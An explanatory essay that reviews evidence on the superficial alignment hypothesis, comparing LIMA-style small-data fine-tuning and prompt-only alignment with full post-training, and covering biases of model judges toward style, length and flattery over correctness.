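# Where small-data and in-context alignment fall short of full post-training

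## What the superficial alignment hypothesis claims

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a large language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill while it trains on raw text, and that the later training that turns it into an assistant only teaches it what an assistant's answer looks like. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *LIMA* and reported an experiment in which 1,000 examples were enough to make a competent chatbot. Released assistants go through far more training than that, and researchers have argued since 2023 about what the extra training adds.

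In this debate, "alignment" means only getting a model to follow instructions and answer in ways people like. Success at this is weak evidence of whether a powerful system would have safe goals.

### From base model to assistant

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and it writes by repeating that prediction. In pre-training, developers run the model over web pages, books and code, and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of text at five to fifty trillion tokens or more.

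The result is a base model, which continues text. Lambert gives the example prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the same name, adds his dates in office and stops. Both models give the right name, but only Tülu 3 responds as if it had been asked a question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) lists other ways in which base models fall short as chatbots: they repeat the question, make up further questions, add loosely related context, or give answers that are incoherent or of little help.

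Post-training is all the training that comes after. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for which developers collect pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good response $y^\star$. They then train the model to reproduce the response token by token, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\!\left(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t}\right)$$

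where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token. Only the response counts towards this loss, as *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models, explains. The model reads the prompt but gets no training in writing prompts. When the prompts are instructions, the usual name is instruction tuning.

Preference tuning works from comparisons instead. A person, or nowadays often another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each response a score $r$, so that the chance of the winner $y_w$ beating the loser $y_l$ comes out as

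$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting far from where SFT left it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly.

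Some answers can be checked without a judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task and earns a reward if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. Developers rely heavily on this method for models that write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

A base model can also pick up a task from its prompt. When the prompt gives instructions and a few worked examples before the question, the model continues the pattern with no change to its weights. Using this method to make a base model act as an assistant is called in-context alignment. Small-data alignment instead changes the weights through SFT on roughly a thousand chosen examples.

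Full post-training, the multi-stage process behind released assistants, uses much more data, and the amount has grown. Lambert estimates that OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 instruction examples and 100,000 preference comparisons, and that Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million of each. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with SFT on about 2.25 million examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 2,152,112 SFT examples and 259,922 preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace.

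Many developers now add a mid-training stage between pre-training and post-training, using a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. *Position* describes this text as unlabelled and typically domain-specific. Olmo 3's mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens also includes instruction data and reasoning traces, which the team added deliberately. The 32B model's average score on a suite of mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7 during this stage. A base model made this way has already been trained on many worked answers before alignment begins.

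### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues define the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. A base model can continue a forum quarrel, a recipe or a contract, each of which belongs to a different subdistribution of the text it has learned to imitate. According to the hypothesis, alignment steers the model toward the subdistribution in which somebody helpful is answering a question.

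They infer that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should tune a pre-trained model sufficiently. They do not define "sufficiently", and much of the later dispute depends on what that word means. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) likewise object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" are left undefined.

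Zhou and colleagues cite *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) for the corollary, but its findings were more mixed than the citation suggests. In classification, multiple choice and questions answered by extracting a passage, adding a few hundred labelled examples often improved performance as much as adding billions of parameters. In open question answering, where the model has to recall specific information, a larger training set did not improve performance.

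The LIMA training set holds 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Four hundred are questions and answers from Stack Exchange, half of them from its science and technology sites. Another 200 are wikiHow articles, 150 are stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 come from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. Zhou and colleagues wrote the other 200 responses themselves. They wanted varied prompts and uniform responses, so they kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it was the top answer, scored at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and avoided the first person. Many of the responses they wrote begin by acknowledging the question. Thirteen of the prompts are toxic or malicious, and the responses to them are full or partial refusals that include an explanation.

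They then fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on this set for 15 epochs (passes through the data), with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model's predictions on held-out text got worse while its answers got better, so they picked a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs by hand, based on its responses to 50 development prompts.

The test consisted of 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of the paper's authors. The two groups had talked a good deal beforehand, and the paper acknowledges that they shared some assumptions as a result. Crowd workers compared a response from LIMA with one from a rival, sampled in April 2023, and either chose the better one or said that neither was significantly better. LIMA's response was preferred or judged equal in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58%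 with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. It also tended to beat Alpaca 65B, the same LLaMA model fine-tuned by the team on 52,000 examples. The judgements were not arbitrary, since two crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time, with partial credit for ties.

"Equal or preferred" counts ties in LIMA's favor. The same figures mean that people strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of comparisons and Claude in 54%. Still, this was a striking result in 2023 for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's responses without comparing them to other models' responses, and found that half were excellent and only six failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of those prompts resembled something in the training set. On 20 prompts that did not, 45% of the responses were excellent and 20% failed. Further experiments in the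 same paper, on dialogue and on the size and quality of the training set, also supported the hypothesis.

The LIMA paper acknowledges that its method is hard to scale because good examples take a lot of mental effort to write. It also acknowledges that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, because an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can lead to a weak response. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent.

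A larger gap than either of these is that the study never put LIMA's base model, LLaMA 65B, through full post-training. Of the five rivals, only Alpaca 65B is known to share that base model, and it had only SFT. Claude, Bard and the OpenAI models had more post-training but were built on other base models. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning on 1,000 good examples can achieve a lot, and can beat fine-tuning on 52,000 worse ones. It cannot show how much better the same model would have been with everything a commercial developer does in post-training.

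### Four claims in one

The hypothesis and the arguments that have grown up around it contain four claims:

1. Knowledge and ability come almost entirely from pre-training.
2. Alignment changes style and format.
3. A few examples are therefore enough. Performance reaches saturation early, the point after which more examples no longer raise the score.
4. The weights therefore need not change at all, because a good prompt will do.

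Claims 1 and 2 define the hypothesis, and claim 3 is its corollary. Claim 4 came from Lin and colleagues in December 2023. They gave a base model a system prompt and three fixed examples, and on their own set of 1,000 instructions it matched or beat some models trained with SFT or RLHF.

Early evidence for claim 1 came from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Some individual scores changed more. The score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the score on SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. OpenAI also warned that free-response questions don't allow an equally fair comparison, because a model that follows instructions has an advantage in answering them. The result therefore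 covers only multiple-choice questions, where a base model's lack of polish matters least.

Lin and colleagues tested claim 2 directly. They had an aligned model, Llama 2 chat, write responses, then checked how highly the untuned base model ranked each token in them. The aligned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that shifted most were words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry". This is good evidence that the two models share most of their knowledge, but weaker evidence that the remaining difference is cosmetic. The base model ranked each token after reading the aligned model's answer up to that point, and continuing a good answer is easier than starting one. The percentages also give every token the same weight, although a single token in a calculation can decide whether the result is right.

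Claim 2 may hold for some tasks and fail for others. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of alignment that a change to the model's final output layer can capture. That part was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but it fell short of the fully aligned model on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason why only changes to the last layer should count as superficial, but the difference between the tasks remains even if they are right.

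The word "therefore" in claims 3 and 4 is the weak point of the argument. Suppose a base model solves a type of problem in one attempt out of fifty. In one sense it already has the ability, but making it succeed nearly every time might take ten examples or a million, and we can't tell which from claim 1. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that scores on reasoning tasks keep improving as examples are added, and concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that slow saturation does not refute the idea that the knowledge was already there, and they restate the hypothesis in terms of the length of the program needed to bring a pre-trained model to a given score. Their own measurements fit parts of both positions, since pre-training makes high scores attainable but reaching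 them can still take a lot of added information.

OpenAI had defended claim 1 while rejecting claim 4 more than a year before LIMA. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT's training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts alone had trouble bringing out. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs even when GPT-3 got a prefix meant to put it in an instruction-following mode. OpenAI's reason for thinking that the training taught little was its size, less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. That reason has lost some force. At Olmo 3, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days needed to produce the first 32B reasoning model, and a further reinforcement learning run of 21 days on a smaller number of chips followed. (These are calendar days, and a day of post-training does not always keep the whole cluster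 busy.)

Lambert mostly keeps claim 1 and drops claims 2 and 3. His Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes post-training as elicitation, or bringing out abilities a model already has. Its example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 through better post-training, with most of pre-training unchanged. On this view, a change of that size is not superficial, and good chat benchmark results from a few thousand examples are weak evidence of harder abilities. By 2026, Lambert considered it an open question whether very large reinforcement learning runs still only elicit existing abilities or teach new ones.

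Conversely, if a model learns to do a task well from a few examples, that does not show it could already do the task, because the examples may have taught it quickly. Kirstain and colleagues explain their gains from a few hundred examples by arguing that when a task has few possible answers, a strategy for solving one example transfers to the next, so a model can learn it from little data. LIMA's success would be expected if claim 1 were true, but it would not be surprising if claim 1 were only partly true.

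"Superficial" is also used in a sense that concerns weights. Methods such as LoRA adapt a model by training a small add-on with less than 1% as many parameters as the model, and some researchers take this as support for the hypothesis. A small add-on can still need a large training dataset, so this evidence has little bearing on claim 3.

### What counts as falling short

A finding that small-data or in-context alignment falls short of full post-training is meaningful only for a fixed base model, task, measure of success and post-training recipe. A gap under those conditions counts against claim 3 or claim 4 for that task. It does not refute claim 1, because full post-training may only have brought out what the base model had already learned.

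The base model has to be the same because otherwise pre-training could explain any difference, as it could when LIMA is compared with GPT-4. Outsiders often cannot arrange this. For example, Qwen 3 32B was one of the strongest open models of its size when Olmo 3 came out, but its base model has not been released. People also disagree about whether mid-training belongs to pre-training or post-training. The Interconnects essay counts it as post-training, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran most of their experiments on versions of Olmo 3 and a smaller model, SmolLM3, saved before mid-training. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised both the share of tasks a model solved on its first attempt and the share it solved at least once in several attempts. The second increase suggests that the model could solve a wider range of problems,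 not just solve the same ones more reliably. A thousand examples might therefore look adequate when added to a mid-trained model but not when added to the version before it.

The task and the measure matter just as much, as the successive versions of Olmo 3 Think 32B make plain. Ettinger and colleagues tested the model after each stage of post-training:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After a longer run |
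|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference of a model judge) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

After SFT, the IFBench score nearly doubled, but the MMLU score did not meaningfully improve. AlpacaEval reports a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. From DPO to the final version, this win rate fell by more than nine points, while accuracy on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, rose by more than seven. LIMA's human study measured preferences, as AlpacaEval does, and did not include a benchmark of correct answers.

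"Full post-training" has no fixed size. The last two columns of the table come from the same reinforcement learning run, after 750 steps for the first release and 2,300 for the second. The team ended the run at 2,300 steps because it ran out of computing power, while scores were still rising. A small-data model that scored 40 on IFBench would trail the first release by about 8 points and the second by about 28.

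## Preferred answers and correct answers

The evidence for LIMA came from people choosing the response they liked better. Accuracy instead measures how often a model's final answer matches a known correct one. Several experiments have found models fine-tuned on chat examples that do well on human preference but badly on accuracy.

*MetaAI*, an early forum post about LIMA, objected to the lack of benchmark tests and to counting ties together with wins. Without the ties, raters preferred LIMA's response to GPT-4's in only 18% of all comparisons. The post treats a rater's preference as a draw from a normal distribution, with a tie whenever the draw lands near zero. On that assumption LIMA would win 29% of comparisons with GPT-4 if raters always had to choose, and 34% with Claude, 45% with Bard, 54% with DaVinci003 and 64% with Alpaca. (Simply throwing out the ties gives 24% against GPT-4.)

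Some commenters defended the human study. One argued that benchmark questions may leak into training data, that some benchmarks are badly built, and that even competing with GPT-4 was hard in 2023. Another doubted that alignment training would raise scores on a knowledge test such as MMLU, which is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. These points are fair, but they don't establish how often people prefer the correct answer.

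### How model judges work

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many later studies use a language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to do this. The judge can compare two responses and pick the better one or declare a tie, score a single response, or grade with the help of a reference solution.

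AlpacaEval uses the first method on 805 instructions. For each instruction $x$, the judge gives a probability $f$ that the tested model's response $z_m$ is better than a baseline model's response $z_b$. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*:

$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

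Model judges predict human choices fairly well. Leaving out ties, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their study with GPT-4 as the judge, it preferred LIMA's response to its own 19% of the time, about as often as the human raters did.

A judge that agrees with people can still miss errors. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues with ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Some of these were basic problems that it could solve when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Asking GPT-4 to work out its own solution before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it generate the solution separately, then giving the judge that solution as a reference, cut them to 3.

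Length has a large effect too. GPT-4 Turbo is AlpacaEval's baseline, so it scores 50% against itself. Dubois and colleagues told the same model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate rose to 64.3%. When they told it to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, the win rate fell to 22.9%. To correct for this they fit a regression to the judge's choices:

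$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(\Delta\ell / \mathrm{sd}(\Delta\ell)\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two responses, and $\gamma_x$ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. The same three versions of GPT-4 Turbo then score between 41.9% and 51.6%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction needs both long and short responses from each model, and can give a bad estimate without them. The correction also does not adjust for tone or formatting.

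In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a high-scoring model's responses to Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark scored by a model judge. Changing one important fact in each response lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the responses lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since one false statement leaves the rest of a response intact while a change of tone affects every sentence. Even so, 13% is a small penalty for a major factual error.

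Feuer and colleagues also had four judges rate separate qualities of each response. The style rating correlated at 0.999 with the overall verdict, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The judges produced all of these ratings themselves, so the style rating may partly reflect their overall preference for the response.

### Models trained to imitate ChatGPT

People can make the same mistake as model judges. In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported that the resulting models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA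 7B and LLaMA 13B on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this data, the upper figure being 200 times the size of LIMA's training set.

Seventy-one crowd workers compared the imitation model's responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. More data soon stopped improving these ratings. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

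The benchmark scores were much worse. On MMLU, on the programming test HumanEval and on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the imitation models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. LLaMA 13B scored 20 on Natural Questions before fine-tuning and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. What the models had picked up was ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time, and the model with the most imitation data 81% of the time. GPT-4 described 57% of the base model's outputs as authoritative in tone, and 98% of the imitation model's. Crowd workers without expert knowledge, or without the time to check, could easily miss the errors underneath. (The team had already removed coding prompts from the human test because crowd workers could not review them reliably.)

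Gudibande and colleagues agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis that pre-training is the main source of a model's abilities, and they recommend building better base models over collecting more imitation data. Their comparison with ChatGPT, like LIMA's with GPT-4, provides little evidence about full post-training, because ChatGPT had a stronger base model. A modest amount of data did help when it matched the test. About 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions raised LLaMA 13B's score from 20 to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's.

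A result from Zheng and colleagues holds the base model fixed and changes only the amount of conversation data. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to make versions of a chatbot called Vicuna, then had GPT-4 score each version out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions:

| Fine-tuning data for LLaMA 7B | MT-Bench, scored by GPT-4 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| 3,000 selected conversations (4.8 million tokens) | 5.95 | 37.3 |
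| Full set (370 million tokens) | 6.00 | 47.1 |

Someone relying on GPT-4's scores would stop at 3,000 conversations, which delivered less than a fifth of the gain on MMLU. The imitation study found no improvement on MMLU from similar data and a base model of the same size, and it is not clear why the two studies differ. But in both, a judge's ratings levelled off early and did not track accuracy.

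Feuer and colleagues found a similar split across many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The size of the SFT dataset was the strongest predictor of scores for knowledge, instruction following and safety, but not of the Arena-Hard score. The datasets differed in more than size, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

### LIMA's data under two kinds of test

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tested LIMA's training data with both kinds of evaluation. They fine-tuned each of two open base models from MosaicML, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or the larger "Instruct" set that MosaicML had used for its own assistant. The Instruct set had 59,300 examples for the smaller model and 56,200 for the larger. The first evaluation was a suite of 34 benchmarks, mostly short questions with definite answers. In the second, GPT-4 chose between responses to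 LIMA's 300 test prompts and could not declare a tie.

The Instruct models did better on the benchmarks at both sizes, but GPT-4 preferred the LIMA models' answers in 54.7% of comparisons at 7B and 60.7% at 30B. It still preferred them when the test prompts came from the Instruct data, so the result wasn't only due to testing LIMA on prompts like those it was trained on.

The next experiment separated the effects of the amount and kind of data. On the benchmarks, a 30B model trained on a random 1,000 examples from the Instruct set matched one trained on the full set, while the 7B model needed 5,000 examples. Yet GPT-4 preferred the LIMA model to this 1,000-example Instruct model 79.5% of the time. With equal amounts of data, the kind of data determined which evaluation a model did well on.

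Mixing the two kinds of training data largely removed the conflict. The mixed models nearly matched the full Instruct models on the benchmarks. GPT-4 preferred the mixed 7B model to the LIMA 7B model in 65.1% of comparisons, and the mixed 30B model to the LIMA 30B model in 46.7%.

This supports small-data alignment, since a few thousand examples were enough to do well on both measures. The support is limited because the benchmarks involve picking an option or giving a short answer, and Kirstain and colleagues had already found that a few hundred examples help a lot with such tasks. On the preference side, Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA models wrote longer responses with more bullet points. They allow that GPT-4 may simply have preferred wordier answers, but they did not analyse length.

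### LIMA data against task data

Raghavendra and colleagues ran a similar comparison on reasoning problems in 2024. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of the task being tested, with the same training set-up. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and SubQA, whose questions take two steps. For example, to say which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, the model first has to identify her as Shirley Temple. GPT-4o then compared the two models' responses, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study.

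| | GSM8K | SubQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, LIMA data | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy, task data | 46.5% | 36% |
| GPT-4o prefers the LIMA model | 84.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o prefers the task model | 0.24% | 57% |
| GPT-4o prefers neither | 14.2% | 23% |

On GSM8K, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's response on 84.4% of questions, although the task model was right three times as often. Some of those preferences must have been on questions that both models got wrong, where favoring the better-written response does no harm, but that cannot explain all of them. The task model's accuracy was 31.8 percentage points higher, so it must have been right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of questions. GPT-4o did not prefer the LIMA model on only 15.6% of questions. Assuming it judged the same responses that the accuracy test scored, it therefore preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16%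 of the test.

On SubQA, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model. The test has only 100 questions, so the percentages are rough, but the result shows that GPT-4o does not always favour LIMA's style. The difference may arise because a judge can recognise a wrong fact more easily than a calculation error, though the experiment did not test this.

LIMA's examples were meant to produce a good general assistant, not to teach arithmetic, while the rival model had trained on the exact type of problem in the test. The rival also wrote in an unattractive format, which a judge using a prompt designed for chat has some reason to mark down. Its training answers consist of a sub-question, two asterisks and a one-line calculation, repeated as needed, with four hash marks before the final number.

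Both models had only 1,000 examples, so the comparison on its own is no evidence that small-data alignment falls short of full post-training. The task model's 46.5% might even count in favour of small datasets. The evidence that accuracy keeps rising with more examples comes from the same paper's scaling curves. The GSM8K result instead undermines the inference from a high win rate to a capable model. Someone who asks how many hair clips Natalia sold wants the right number, however pleasant the explanation. LIMA's results against its rivals could have looked much the same whether or not the model was good at mathematics.

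### Newer judges

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and some known biases have weakened since. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict on two similar answers only 65% of the time when they swapped the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the answers hardly changed their verdicts.

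The preference for chat formatting has lasted longer. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of responses with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Preferences about length varied, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B clearly favouring longer responses and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favouring shorter ones.

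GPT-4o had the weakest preference for markdown of the five judges and almost no preference about length, yet it chose the LIMA model's wrong answers on GSM8K. This suggests that correcting for length and formatting would not have been enough to fix that result.

Judges also differ from people about content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. They showed the pairs to people, reward models and three commercial models acting as judges. On average across these features, the models' preferences went against the human majority in about 39% of cases. The commercial judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Developers also use reward models to train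 assistants, so a bias in a reward model can affect an assistant's behaviour as well as its score.

Using cheaper judges may bring back some of the faded biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text and are 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language-model judges. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

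A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that frontier judges are more accurate than open-weight ones on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better response, but tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Six frontier judges provided about as much evidence as two independent judges. Adding five open-weight judges raised the equivalent to nearly four.

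Narrowing the judge's job works better where a correct answer exists. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) first tested one general-purpose judge on whether whole solutions were sound, and its ratings agreed poorly with human labels on 80 examples. The paper then used five narrower judges. One checked only the final answer, and the other four each checked for one type of reasoning error. Together they reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

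## Aligning a base model through its prompt alone

Lin and colleagues make the main case for replacing alignment training with a good prompt. Their 2023 study compared base and aligned models token by token, then tested a prompt that gives the base model an assistant's style.

### The token comparison

The aligned model answers a query $q$ by taking its most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), which gives a response $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ The rank $\eta_t$ of the token at position $t$ depends on how many other tokens $v$ the base model gives a higher probability, after the same query and the same response so far:

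$$\eta_t = 1 + \#\big\{v : P_{\mathrm{base}}(v \mid q, o_{<t}) > P_{\mathrm{base}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\big\}$$

Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the rank $\eta_t$ is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3.

In Llama 2 chat 7B's responses, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted share was 4.8% for Vicuna 7B, which has the same base model but only had SFT, and 5.2% for Mistral 7B Instruct. When asked about the smallest breed of dog, Llama 2 chat named the Chihuahua and gave its weight and length, and most of those words were also the base model's first choice.

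In all three pairs of models, the frequently shifted tokens included stylistic words and the token that ends a response. The end token affects more than style, because a base model that ranks it too low will keep writing after it has answered. Some shifts may also come from the set-up, since the aligned model received each query in its official chat format and the base model received it in a plainer template.

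Lin and colleagues also found that the differences shrink as the response goes on. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. They took this as further evidence that alignment is superficial. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) found the same decline between base and instruction-tuned models, but attributes it to the longer context making up for the difference between them.

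### When a few tokens decide the answer

An invented example shows how much this can hide. A jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount, and someone asks for the original price. The aligned model writes, "The sale price is 80% of the original, so the original was 80 / 0.8 = 100 dollars." The base model alone would have written, "The discount is 20% of 80, which is 16, so the original was 96 dollars."

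In the token comparison, the base model differs at the second word, where it ranks "discount" above "sale". After "The sale price is", the correct method is the natural continuation, and the base model's top choice may match every later token, including "100". The comparison would then record one shifted position out of about 23. Although the base model alone gets the question wrong, the shifted word would look unimportant and the correct answer would count as part of the base model's existing knowledge.

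Real responses have many such positions. Llama 2 chat 7B averaged 247 words per response on Lin and colleagues' test, so a shifted share of 7.8% means about 20 or more shifted tokens in each. Lin and colleagues report that the base model can answer the dog question fluently if it starts from "Thank you for asking! The". That works well for a fact the model has memorised, but it is less clear that a polite opening would help with the jacket.

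Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team tested directly how much a few tokens matter. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions that had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, under training recipes called SimpleRL and DAPO. The base model writes the response, but wherever the two models' next-token probabilities differ by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the trained model picks the token:

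$$x_t \sim \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{base}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}\big) > \varepsilon \\ \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The team also ran the experiment in reverse, putting the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses. On AIME 2024, the results were:

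| Swap | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base responses | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL responses | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into base responses | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens into DAPO responses | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A few per cent of the tokens therefore accounted for the whole gain from training. The tokens on which the models disagreed included common function words, and the base model's choices mostly looked reasonable, even though they led to wrong solutions.

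Most of these decisive tokens would not count as shifted in Lin and colleagues' scheme. At the positions where the models differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. This is good evidence that abilities come from pre-training, because the base model already had the better token among its candidates. But it undermines the argument that the change must be cosmetic if few tokens change, although this kind of training differs from the chat alignment that Lin and colleagues studied.

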